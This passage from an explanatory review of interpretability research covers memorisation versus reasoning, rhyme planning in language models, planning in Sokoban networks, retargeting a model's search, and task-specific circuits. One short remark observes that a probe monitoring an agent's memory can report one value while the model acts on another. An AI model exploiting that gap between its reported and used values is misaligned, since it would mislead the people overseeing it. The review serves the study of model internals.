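*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) looked for memory in the weights without choosing layers or heads for each task. The method uses curvature, which measures how sharply a model's error rises when its weights change. Average curvature is high for directions in the weights that the model uses for many texts and low for directions it uses for only a few, even if changing those ruins its performance on the few. If a model recites memorised passages using directions it needs for little else, removing the low-curvature directions should remove its ability to recite them.

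They wrote each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\,u_i v_j^\top$$

Each piece responds to the input pattern $v_j$ and writes in the direction $u_i$, with strength $C_{ij}$. Its curvature is approximately $\lambda_i \mu_j$, where $\lambda_i$ measures how much the gradients vary along $u_i$ and $\mu_j$ measures how much the inputs vary along $v_j$. In three late layers of OLMo-2 7B, the researchers kept the highest-curvature pieces that together made up 60% of the total curvature and deleted the rest.

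| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Factual questions with the source in the prompt | 93–99% |
| Factual questions without the source | 74–86% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised passages | 3–16% |

Arithmetic behaved like memory, although most people would call it reasoning. In one problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The edit also affected some facts more than others. Accuracy on questions about companies' chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on more common facts, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed.

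These results come from only one kind of edit, so they don't show a double dissociation. Reciting 48 tokens without a mistake may just be easier to disrupt than the other tasks. The edit also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, so it did some general damage. An edit that harmed logic but spared recitation would show that recitation isn't just easier to disrupt.

Existing studies may already show a double dissociation between contextual memory (facts in the prompt) and parametric memory (facts in the weights). Ablating retrieval heads harms the use of facts in the prompt but spares facts in the weights, while Merullo and colleagues' edit harms facts in the weights more than facts in the prompt. The dissociation is imperfect because the studies used different models and questions, but it suggests that "memory" covers at least two processes and so fails the one-to-one grade.

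### Memorised answers that reuse reasoning

Memorising and reasoning can also share steps. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on problems in which 5% of the answers were deliberately wrong. For example, the training data for one model included "3012+2473=7143", although the true sum is 5485. The model had to memorise such false answers to reproduce them.

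Early in training, the addition model gave the true sums even for these items, though its training data never included those answers. It later learned the false answers but still computed the true ones. When Du and colleagues converted the activations at layer 2 directly into a prediction, the first digit matched the true sum about 50% of the time and the false answer about 10% of the time. One layer later, the false digit had almost completely replaced the true one.

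A second task tested whether the memorised answers depend on this computation. The model learned single facts, such as that Drew is Adam's mentor and that Drew has a crush on Helen, and then had to name the crush of Adam's mentor. To work this out, it needs the intermediate name, Drew. Removing the information about this name made memorised false answers less likely, even though simply recalling an answer to the whole question wouldn't require it. The removal harmed genuine reasoning more.

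Memorisation depends on reasoning more than the reverse. When Du and colleagues replaced the activations of the addition model's upper neurons with those from before it had memorised anything, the false answers largely disappeared and correct addition survived. So they could remove memorisation alone, but removing the reasoning steps damaged both. In Merullo and colleagues' experiments, too, recitation collapsed while logic survived. The models in *Reason to Rote* had at most eight layers, and they memorised exceptions to rules they had already learned. A seat number or a telephone number follows no rule, so a large model may store it differently.

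### The value a model reports and the value it uses

A model may represent a single remembered item in more than one way. Steele and colleagues gave models a colour and a rule, such as "blue and green objects go to Anna, and red and brown ones go to Ben", then asked for either the colour or the person. They used Distributed Alignment Search to train one small set of directions to change the reported colour and another to change the reported person. The table shows how often patching each set changed each answer.

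| Model | Directions trained on | Colour changed | Person changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Colour | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Person | 32% | 100% |
| Falcon3-3B | Colour | 100% | 49% |
| Falcon3-3B | Person | 29% | 100% |

The researchers could make Qwen report a different colour while it still applied the rule to the original one. The separation was much weaker in Falcon3, where changing the reported colour also changed the person about half the time. A third model couldn't apply the rule, so it provided no evidence. Each result comes from a single training run of the method, which can find directions that affect the model's behaviour only when patched.

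Steele and colleagues interpret the second set of directions as the colour that the model reasons with. These directions might instead carry the conclusion, "Anna" or "Ben", that the model has already reached. In that case, the experiment separates a remembered value from an inference based on it, rather than two copies of the same value. Testing the same directions with a new rule, under which blue objects go to Ben, could distinguish these explanations. If the directions carry a colour, patching them should make the model name the person that the new rule requires.

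The difference matters to anyone who monitors an agent by reading its memory. A probe trained to predict the budget in the travel agent's output could show 900 euros while the model uses another figure to choose a hotel.

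## Testing the planner

The travel agent's log can look the same whether the model plans or improvises. When the agent books a cheap flight, it may be saving money for the hotel, or it may just have taken the first fare under the limit. If the model is planning, something in its activations already represents the hotel booking and affects the choice of flight. If it is improvising, it picks each step from the text so far and deals with the hotel only when it reaches that step.

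### Two conditions for a plan

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, define planning in a language model as having an internal representation of a later word or idea that has two effects. The representation must cause the model to produce it at some point after the next token, which they call forward planning, and to write a lead-up that suits it, which they call backward planning.

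Suppose a researcher changes the network's internal representation of the expected hotel price from 200 to 500 euros. If the model later writes 500 for the hotel but books the same flight, only the first condition holds. If it writes 500 and switches to a cheaper flight, both conditions hold.

Hanna and Ameisen give "The capital of Texas is Austin" as an example that doesn't count as planning. A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from naming the city. But it would write "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation doesn't affect the word in between. Decoding a later word with a probe isn't enough to show planning either, since the model may not use the information the probe decodes. A probe could even predict the later output of a model that only counts 0, 2, 4, 6, which takes no planning.

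Planning a series of actions usually involves more than aiming at a known outcome. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), a study of a game-playing network, defines an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. Most experiments on language models look for a target and the steps leading up to it, but don't test whether the model evaluates possible sequences.

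### The "rabbit" experiment

Rhyming couplets suit these tests because the first line determines the sound at the end of the second, and the model has to write several words before it gets there. A model that plans would choose a rhyme first and write towards it, while one that improvises would write most of the line and then choose a word that rhymes.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the test in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). According to *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), the Anthropic team gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Using a transcoder that spans several layers, the team found features for "rabbit" that were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

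When the team suppressed these features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The words before the last one changed too, because "like a starving" would make no sense before "habit". This result meets both conditions. When the team added a feature for "green", the model produced that word, although it neither rhymed nor fitted the context.

The experiment is persuasive but small. Maar and colleagues point out that it uses a few examples from one closed model, so outsiders can't repeat it.

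### Steering rhymes in 23 open models

Maar and colleagues replaced the transcoder with steering vectors, which are average differences in activations, like those that can switch an agent's choice of tool. To make one such vector, they took the average activation at the end of first lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and multiplied the result by 1.5. Adding this vector at one position should make the model rhyme with "pain" instead of "sick". They tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on ten groups of rhyming words, using 85 lines per group to calculate the vectors and 20 to test them.

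Steering at the last word of the first line worked in all the models. It produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally produced the right one, except in the two models that were worst at rhyming.

To test for backward planning, the team took a second line such as "And stood for years, enduring every trick", deleted "trick" and the whole first line, which ended in "brick", and had the model complete the rest. If the remaining words lead up to a rhyme with "brick", the model should supply one more often than chance. All 23 models did so. Lines written under steering led up to the new rhyme almost as well as ordinary lines led up to the original one.

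The team concludes that this kind of planning is universal and starts at 1 billion parameters. The steering result alone is weak support for that. The residual stream at the last word represents the word that the next line has to rhyme with, so changing it is a little like changing the prompt. A model that generated most of the line without planning the rhyme, and retrieved the required sound only near the end, would also switch to the new rhyme.

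The regeneration result is stronger because the lead-up has changed too. But it doesn't show how early the lead-up starts, since the final two or three words could account for most of the result. In Gemma 2 9B, the only model the team examined closely, two attention heads carry the rhyme from the end of the first line into the second. They attend to it throughout the second line but usually affect the next word only towards the end.

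These two heads account for much of what steering does. In one couplet, the unsteered model preferred "every trick" to "sun and rain" by 2.6 logits, while the steered model preferred "sun and rain" by 5.48. Giving the unsteered model only the two heads' steered activations led it to prefer "sun and rain" by 4.61, so they recovered

$$\frac{4.61 - (-2.6)}{5.48 - (-2.6)} = 89\%$$

of the effect. In the other three couplets the share was between 59% and 93%.

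### Little backward planning in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen began with a much shorter plan. A model completing "Someone who handles financial records is" has to write "an" if it's going to write "accountant", and "a" for most other jobs. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a", and only the largest reliably wrote "an" where it was needed.

Transcoders revealed features for "accountant" that were already active before the model wrote the article. Ablating them made "an" less likely. In the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which often get the article wrong, multiplying the features by five corrected many mistakes. Both interventions had almost no effect on the article when the noun takes "a", probably because the model writes "a" by default and needs the plan only to write "an".

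Hanna and Ameisen tested whether the features for "accountant" raise the score of "an" directly, much as some tool vectors raise the score of a tool's name. When they repeated the interventions while holding all the other features fixed, the effects became much weaker, so the plan works largely through other features that determine the article. This is good evidence that the model plans, but only one word ahead.

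Couplets gave a different result. The largest model wrote a perfect rhyme about 60% of the time. In the circuits that Hanna and Ameisen traced, its method was close to improvisation, apart from a look back at the first line. The rhyme generally had little influence on the first part of the second line. Then features that detect the approaching end of a line became active and made the model attend to the end of the first line. The model retrieved the required sound from there and picked a word to match.

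The researchers also replaced the rhyme features at the end of the first line with those from another couplet. The largest models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so they plan forward. To test backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the original second line and from the one generated after the swap, then had the steered model complete each. It produced the new rhyme equally often in both cases, so the new line led up to that rhyme no better than the original did.

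This seems to contradict Maar and colleagues, who found a lead-up in every model. But Hanna and Ameisen kept steering the model towards the new rhyme while it chose the last word, which could hide a small difference between the two lines. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the steering, so any effect on the last word had to come from the words of the second line. Their test is better at detecting a weak lead-up, while Hanna and Ameisen's result suggests that the lead-up isn't strong.

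Hanna and Ameisen's last experiment fits both results. In a small minority of couplets, they found features for a specific upcoming word, such as "night" just before "in the night". When they added such features to a model as it continued simple children's stories, it sometimes wrote a suitable phrase containing the word, and larger models did this more often. These models may therefore plan a phrase but rarely a whole line.

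### A coming rhyme that most models don't use

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) asked where in the text the information about the rhyme is and whether the model uses it there. They studied 14 Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters.

The researchers first trained linear probes on 1,000 couplets to predict the word that would end the second line. The probes did well at the line break, about eight tokens before that word appeared. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. In the largest model of each family, the signal was clearly stronger at the line break than at the first word of the second line. So all three families seem to meet the readable grade for planning.

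Ma and Rui then used activation patching. Their prompts differed only in the last word of the first line, for example "fright" or "fear". They copied activations from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear". The table shows the results when they patched all layers at one position.

| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
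|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the signal at the line break. The other models continued to rely on the last word itself. A probe can read the signal in their line-break activations, but replacing it changes almost nothing. The signal may be there only because the line break attends to the word before it.

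In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the last word in a single layer worked throughout the network, whatever the line break contained. This suggests that these models don't have a backup that hides the effect. If they did, patching the last word should also fail once the line break has a copy of the original rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word stopped working at around layer 30. From there on, patching the line break worked instead, and peaked at 63% in layer 33.

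Ma and Rui traced this handover to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Patching any one head alone had no effect. To isolate the route from the last word to the line break, they changed only the last word, recorded the five heads' outputs at the line break, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise unchanged run. The second line took the new rhyme 57% of the time, which is 90% of the 63% rate achieved by patching the whole residual stream at its best layer. Patching random sets of heads or MLP layers had no effect.

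These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, and the success rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% across pairs. A check with steering vectors for ten groups of rhymes showed the same pattern in the largest model of each family, so the contrast between models is probably reliable, but the list of heads is less certain.

The experiment also measured only the final rhyme, so it doesn't show whether the five heads affect the words before it. The heads may carry a sound to match rather than a chosen word. They meet the causal grade for rhyming, but tests on other tasks are needed to tell whether they meet the selective grade.

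### Where the rhyme studies disagree on scale

All three teams found that larger models generally rhyme better or carry clearer signals of the coming word. The teams reported very different model sizes at which planning starts because they tested different things.

| Study | What the model had to do | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Maar and colleagues | Write a line that favours its own rhyme | All 23 models, from 1 billion parameters |
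| Hanna and Ameisen | Choose "an" for a planned noun | Reliably in Qwen-3 14B, partly in 4B and 8B |
| Hanna and Ameisen | Write a better lead-up to a new rhyme | No Qwen-3 model up to 14B, at least not clearly |
| Ma and Rui | Use the rhyme signal at the line break | Only Gemma-3-27B |

Model size doesn't explain the last row. Maar and colleagues could also steer Gemma 2 9B at the line break, and it's far smaller than the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which doesn't use that position. Something in the design or training of the Gemma models probably matters, but none of these studies identifies it.

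Ma and Rui's negative result covers only one position, the line break. A model that doesn't use the line break may still plan, since it can keep the rhyme at the last word and write towards it from there. The result does show that a readable signal at the line break isn't enough to conclude that a plan is stored there.

### Whether rhyming and acting share a planner

If a network had one planner, the parts that prepare a rhyme should also prepare other things. Maar and colleagues checked this in Gemma 2 9B, where they steered answers to questions as well as rhymes. Steering the answer from "eye" towards "heart" made the model write "a" instead of "an" before the noun, and this worked to some degree in all 23 models. The two heads that carry rhymes in Gemma 2 9B contributed little to these answers, while a different head, in layer 39, seemed particularly important.

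The team concludes that the two tasks involve distinct circuits. Hanna and Ameisen reach a similar conclusion about Qwen-3, which uses different mechanisms to choose an article and to complete a couplet. They describe the result as "piecemeal planning abilities" instead of a unified mechanism. Neither study reports a double dissociation, but the evidence counts against the one-to-one grade because at least two processes could be called the "planner".

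Planning a trip differs from both tasks because the travel agent has several possible intermediate goals, its actions change what it can do next, and it should compare alternatives before committing to one. A rhyme requires none of this, so the rhyme studies show that language models can prepare for a later word but don't show how they prepare for a later action.

### Decoding plans in a navigation agent

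Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested a model in a setting closer to an agent's in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had the open reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B move one step at a time through mazes ranging from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model saw the whole maze as text, reasoned in writing and then chose up, down, left or right.

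The researchers took activations from just before and just after the written reasoning and trained a small transformer to decode the next ten moves from them. The small transformer had to predict all ten at once, so it couldn't build a plausible route by continuing from its own earlier predictions. They counted a prediction as correct only if every move up to a given point matched.

The best decoder got the first move right 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it. But the first five moves were all decoded correctly in 7.3% of cases before the reasoning and in fewer after it. Probes for the layout of the maze also became less accurate, falling from about 75% to 60%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning moves the network's emphasis from the map and the longer route to the next action.

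The evidence for a stored route is thin. Guessing at random would get five moves right only 0.1% of the time, but that is too low a bar, because routes contain straight stretches. Suppose that the agent repeats its previous move 70% of the time (an invented figure). A decoder that could read only the first move, and then guessed that the agent would keep going straight, would get five right in

$$0.415 \times 0.7^4 \approx 10\%$$

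of cases, which is more than the 7.3% observed. The team did try larger and smaller decoders to check that the decoder wasn't solving the maze itself, and the largest wasn't the best. With 3,000 training routes, though, the largest might also have fitted the training data too closely. The higher accuracy after reasoning has a simple explanation too, since by then the model may have written down its next move.

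Patching didn't establish that the agent uses the information the probes read. Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with those from mazes in which the agent or the goal stood on a different square. Patching a single layer at the positions where they had trained the probes had no effect. The agent's choices changed only when they patched every layer at once, either in the text of the maze, which amounts to giving the model a different maze, or at the token just before the action, which amounts to copying in a different answer. They call these experiments preliminary and leave the causal question open.

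So the navigation agent meets the readable grade for its next move and perhaps for a rough map, but it is doubtful that its longer plans meet even that grade. Whether agents follow their written plans is a separate question, which requires tests on whole runs.

### Networks that learned to plan in Sokoban

The best evidence for planning inside a network comes from a much smaller system that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable, and a good player has to look ahead.

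Bush and colleagues studied a type of network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its training was model-free, so it learned from rewards without a built-in component for predicting what its actions would do. Each of its three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the board, and the network updates all of these numbers three times before each move.

The researchers trained linear probes to predict whether a box would later leave each square and in which direction. Each probe received only the 32 numbers for that square. They trained another set to predict the agent's own path. Both sets did far better than probes that received the board itself, and the predicted directions usually formed routes from boxes to targets.

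The researchers could also see how the network built its routes. It extended several paths at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Sometimes it started with a direct route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the decoded plan kept improving. During training, the agent began to benefit from this extra time when the plan representations appeared.

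For a causal test, the researchers built levels that could be solved by a short or a long route and tried to make the network take the long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" at each square on the short route, and the vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route. The table shows how often the agent solved the level by the long route, with the results for random vectors in brackets.

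| Layer altered | Agent's own route | Route of a box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% (33.7%) | 56.2% (31.5%) |
| 2 | 90.1% (29.8%) | 72.7% (30.9%) |
| 3 | 98.8% (27.8%) | 80.6% (4.1%) |

The random vectors sometimes worked too, and their success varied widely between sets, but the probes' vectors did much better overall. In examples of the decoded plans, the network produced a complete new route, though the researchers had specified only its first step. This is what one would expect if they had altered a plan and not just a single move.

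### How the Sokoban network builds its plan

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, went a step further and read part of the planning procedure from the weights. They studied a closely related network and found that it doesn't take a probe to see the plan. In each layer, every one of the 32 numbers forms a channel, a map of the whole board. Many channels stand for one direction, so that a high value on a square means "push the box right when it gets here". The network builds a route in four steps:

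1. Filters that detect boxes, targets and the agent switch on the first squares of a path next to each.
2. Small grids of weights, called kernels, extend each path by a square at a time, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These stop a path from growing and can travel back along it, which erases the last few steps and leaves room for another route.
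4. Where paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Some channels hold moves for the near future and others hold later moves. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, the network stores the second direction in a long-term channel until the first box has passed.

The team classed 59 of the 96 channels in the three layers as path channels. To test this, they erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from the current board. Erasing all 59 path channels this way lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. The last two groups are the same size, so the number of channels erased doesn't explain the difference.

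The network had trained only on boards of 10 by 10 squares, but the researchers got it to solve a 40 by 40 level by multiplying the extension kernels by 1.4. Stronger kernels can sustain longer paths. The researchers also found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four other networks that they trained from different random starting points.

Of the studies described here, this one comes closest to finding a planner inside a network. It meets the causal grade and part of the general one. The selective grade is harder to apply because more than half the channels belong to the planner, and the network only plays Sokoban, so it has no separate memory for facts or choice of tools that could be checked for damage when the planner is disrupted. The network's design also makes the plan easier to find, since it has a fixed place for every square on the board. A transformer has no such map, and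 nobody knows where its arrows would be. Bush and colleagues report signs of planning in a second game and in another type of network, but say that the question remains unanswered for agents in general.

### Retargeting the search

If a language model contained a separable planner, engineers might be able to give the planner a new goal. Wentworth (2022) calls this "Just Retarget the Search" in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. It's the most ambitious use anyone has proposed for such a planner in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

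The proposal assumes that the network has an internal concept that matches something worth aiming at, such as what the user wants. It also assumes that training has produced a general search process, one that can look for ways to reach whatever goal it is given. Engineers would then find both and make the concept the search process's goal.

This would remove the inner alignment problem, the danger that a trained system ends up with a different goal from the one its training was meant to instil. Someone would still have to choose the right goal, and Wentworth doesn't think the method is robust enough to try on a superintelligent system. Engineers would probably have to repeat the operation during training, before a half-formed planner with the wrong goal could cause trouble.

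To count as the planner, a process would have to do more than affect planning. It would need a goal that engineers can change while the rest of the search still works, and it would have to serve many kinds of task. It would also have to be the outermost search. An AI travel agent may search for a flight as part of its search for a good trip, and changing the goal of only the flight search would leave the purpose of the trip unchanged.

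### The case for many heuristics

The main objection, raised in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, is that efficient networks will rely on heuristics, rules of thumb that suit particular tasks. One commenter notes that a model limited to $10^{15}$ operations can't compare $10^{100}$ plans. It might compare ten, or a million, but then the rules that propose those few do most of the work of finding a good plan. If the goal were replaced, those rules would still be tuned to the old one.

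Another gives the example of the chess program Stockfish, which combines search with specialised knowledge about which positions are likely to win. If someone changed its goal to having as many pawns as possible, they could still use the search, but that knowledge would no longer help and its tables of solved endgames would be useless.

Wentworth replies that a system can generate heuristics for new goals. The search method A* ranks each partial route by the distance covered so far plus an estimate of the distance left. In a maze, one can get this estimate by ignoring the walls:

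$$h(x, y) = |x - x_{\text{goal}}| + |y - y_{\text{goal}}|$$

From square (3, 4), the formula estimates 7 steps to a goal at (7, 7). If the goal moves to (2, 5), the same formula gives 2 steps. A memorized table of distances to (7, 7) wouldn't help with the new goal. The dispute is therefore partly about whether training produces a formula or a memorized table.

Wentworth also gives the example of a colleague who had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice and ship books abroad by Christmas. He takes this to suggest that people can search for ways to reach almost any goal, but concedes that most people act from habit most of the time.

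The Sokoban networks offer some support to both sides. The same kernels find routes to targets anywhere on the board, including routes far longer than any in the network's training, so the search works for new goals. But the kernels encode how boxes move in Sokoban, so they couldn't be used for a different kind of problem. If language models contained many small searches like this one, each built for its own task, retargeting a model would require finding all of them.

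In language models, the evidence so far favours the heuristics view. Steering a rhyme does look like small-scale retargeting, since the model adjusts at least some of the earlier words to fit the new sound. But rhymes and answers seem to use different circuits, and Qwen-3 can plan ahead when choosing between "a" and "an", although it hardly plans a line of verse.

The navigation agent's behaviour supports the same conclusion. When Arghal and colleagues put a useless key in the maze, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suspect that the model has learned to associate keys with progress in games. A search for the shortest path to the goal would not produce these detours.

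These results may not hold for newer agents. In ordinary training on text, a model that hasn't prepared for a word still sees the correct lead-up, so training penalizes it little for failing to plan. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning could create more pressure to plan, because the model then has to continue from its own mistakes. Agents increasingly learn to plan through reinforcement learning, and the rhyme studies didn't isolate its effect.

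A more direct experiment would replace a navigation agent's internal representation of the goal and leave the maze in the prompt unchanged. If the agent found its way around the walls to the new square, in mazes the researchers hadn't used to locate that representation, it would have a search that accepts new goals. To support a claim about the travel agent's planner, the same intervention would have to work when the goal is a hotel within budget.

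## Comparing many tasks: does the network divide by function?

In the searches described so far, researchers started from a label and looked for parts of the network that matched it. They can also start from the network, by giving a model many different tasks, finding the parts that matter most for each one, and seeing which tasks depend on the same parts. If the travel agent's model has a planner, tasks that require planning should depend on the same parts, whether they concern trips, recipes or software.

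### Four groups of tasks in six models

Han and colleagues compared 46 tasks from four domains. Eight tasks test language, such as whether "these" goes with "hat" or "hats". Twenty test formal reasoning, which includes arithmetic, logic and computer code. Nine test physical reasoning, such as whether an object will float, and nine test social reasoning, such as how someone feels after losing a competition. Neuroscientists associate each domain with a different brain network, for instance formal reasoning with the multiple-demand network. But many of these tasks have never been tried in a brain scanner, so their assignment to domains is partly a hypothesis.

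The six models had 24 to 123 billion parameters and came from four families. In each model, the researchers used attribution patching to find the 0.1% of MLP neurons with the largest estimated effect on each task. The average overlap (Jaccard index) was 12.9% between two tasks from the same domain and 3.0% between tasks from different domains. A clustering algorithm that sorted the tasks into four groups by overlap alone came close to reproducing the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

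To test causation, the team ablated the neurons identified for one task while the model did another. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they came from different domains. All six models showed this pattern. The table gives the results by domain.

| Domain | Overlap within the domain | Overlap with other domains | Its neurons ablated: drop on its other tasks | Its neurons ablated: drop in other domains | Other domains' neurons ablated: drop on its tasks |
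|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Formal reasoning | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Physical reasoning | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social reasoning | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language shows the clearest separation. Ablating either the language neurons or the reasoning neurons hardly affects the other ability, which is a double dissociation. The evidence that social reasoning is separate is much weaker, and neither of its ablation comparisons was statistically significant.

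The overall averages make the division look sharper than it is in most domains. Formal reasoning has so many tasks that it supplies 190 of the 290 within-domain pairs. If every domain counted equally, the drop within a domain would be 19.1 points instead of 25.9, compared with 2.4 points across domains. A third of those 190 pairs compare two arithmetic tasks, two logic tasks or two coding tasks. Some of these are nearly the same task, such as adding two numbers written as digits and adding two numbers written as words, and would probably share neurons in any network. The overlap between arithmetic and code is more informative, and it was substantially larger than the overlap between arithmetic and physical reasoning.

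Neurons for all four domains were concentrated in the same middle and late layers, and only language neurons were also common in early ones. An engineer therefore couldn't isolate formal reasoning by removing a block of layers.

### Topic, format and the GPT-2 control

Tasks in the same domain also cover similar subjects. Physical reasoning prompts mention objects and materials, while social ones mention people and feelings, so the groups might reflect what the prompts are about rather than how the model solves them.

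Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2 small, which has 124 million parameters. It got both prompts in a pair right for 77% of the language pairs. In every other domain it did so for at most 9% of the pairs, below the 25% expected from guessing, because it tended to give the same answer to both prompts. Tasks from the same domain still overlapped 2.7 times as much as tasks from different domains, but the ratio fell to 1.6 without the language tasks. The researchers conclude that the finer division among kinds of reasoning appears only in models that can do the tasks.

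The control shows that the method doesn't find these four groups in every language model. But the smallest of the six main models is almost 200 times the size of GPT-2 small. Attribution scores also depend on differences between the two prompts, and those differences had little effect on GPT-2's output, so its scores may be mostly noise. A better control would be a large model that has learned the topics but can't yet do the reasoning, such as one from an earlier stage of training.

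The team also used four measures of how similar the prompts were in meaning. Grouping tasks by the best of these recovered the domains less well than grouping them by neuron overlap (0.39 against 0.78). Being in the same domain still predicted overlap after a statistical correction for similar meaning, but the domain's coefficient was 0.14 when the correction used a model that encodes whole sentences, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the three cruder measures. Subject matter may therefore explain a good part of the grouping, though not all of it.

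The tasks' format could explain some of the rest. Seven of the nine physical reasoning tasks give two solved examples followed by a new case. Neurons that respond to this layout and copy the style of the example answers would count as shared physical reasoning neurons. Rewriting half the tasks in another format would test this.

Han and colleagues also suggest why training might divide a network this way. Predicting the next word of a detective novel can require logic, an understanding of motives and some physics, all at once. If the same neurons handled everything, their signals could interfere, and a weight change that improved one ability could damage another. This is a better reason to expect separate parts in a language model than Simon's argument about assembly from stable pieces, but the study didn't test it.

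### No single language circuit in smaller models

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) studied smaller models and reached a less clear-cut result. It compared tasks about the form of language, which it calls formal, with tasks that use language to reason or recall something. This use of "formal" is unrelated to Han's "formal reasoning". The five formal tasks covered grammar, word endings and word categories. The other tasks included naming a country's capital, comparing years and tracking which object is in which box.

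The researchers studied five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, before any chat training. To find a circuit, they ranked the connections between components and kept adding the strongest until the circuit alone recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. During this test, all other connections carried activations from an alternative prompt. This standard is demanding because the circuit has to be sufficient for the task as well as necessary.

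The circuits for the five language tasks had a median overlap of 0.15 on the Jaccard index, compared with 0.11 between a language task and one of the others. If a model had one language circuit, the overlap among language tasks should be large. Nearly all the overlaps were higher than chance, but the tasks didn't cluster into language and everything else. For example, the group containing the circuit for negative words such as "never" merged with comparing years before it merged with word categories.

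Hanna and colleagues then tested each circuit on the other tasks. They measured cross-task faithfulness, which compares the circuit's performance $m_C$ with that of the whole model $m$ and with performance when every activation comes from the alternative prompt, $m_\emptyset$:

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

Suppose the whole model's logit for the right answer is 4 higher than its logit for the wrong one, and 4 lower when all activations are swapped. A circuit whose logit for the right answer is 2.8 higher then has a faithfulness of (2.8 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.85.

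On this measure, the language tasks did form a separate cluster. The median was 0.11 when the circuit for one language task performed another language task, and 0.14 when the circuit for one of the other tasks performed another of those. When a circuit performed a task of the other kind, the median was 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other. The separation was clearer when the researchers built circuits from whole components or from single entries in the components' output vectors.

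The language circuits share something that the other circuits lack, but they are still far from interchangeable. In the invented example, a faithfulness of 0.11 would mean that the model scores the wrong answer about 3.1 logits above the right one.

### Why the two studies disagree

The disagreement is mostly about how much language tasks share with other tasks. The studies differ in several ways that could affect this.

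| | Han and colleagues | Hanna and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Parts compared | Neurons inside MLP layers | Connections among attention heads and whole MLP layers |
| Number of parts per task | Top 0.1% of neurons | Enough connections for 85% of performance (0.7% of them for one grammar task, 3.0% for naming an object's colour) |
| Language tasks | 8, of which 5 test agreement between words | 5 of more varied kinds |
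| Models | 24 to 123 billion parameters, with chat training | 2 to 8 billion parameters, without it |
| Overlap between two language tasks | 9.9% | 15% |
| Overlap between a language task and another task | 1.0% | 11% |

Hanna and colleagues treated each MLP layer as a single unit, and every circuit they found included all of the model's MLP layers. Two tasks that use different neurons in the same layer therefore appear to share a part. Removing the connections common to all the circuits lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10, but this analysis still treated each MLP layer as a single unit. Hanna's finer analysis doesn't settle whether tasks share MLP neurons either, because its "neurons" are entries in the vectors that components add to the residual stream. Each entry of an MLP layer's output mixes contributions from thousands of the neurons that Han and colleagues counted.

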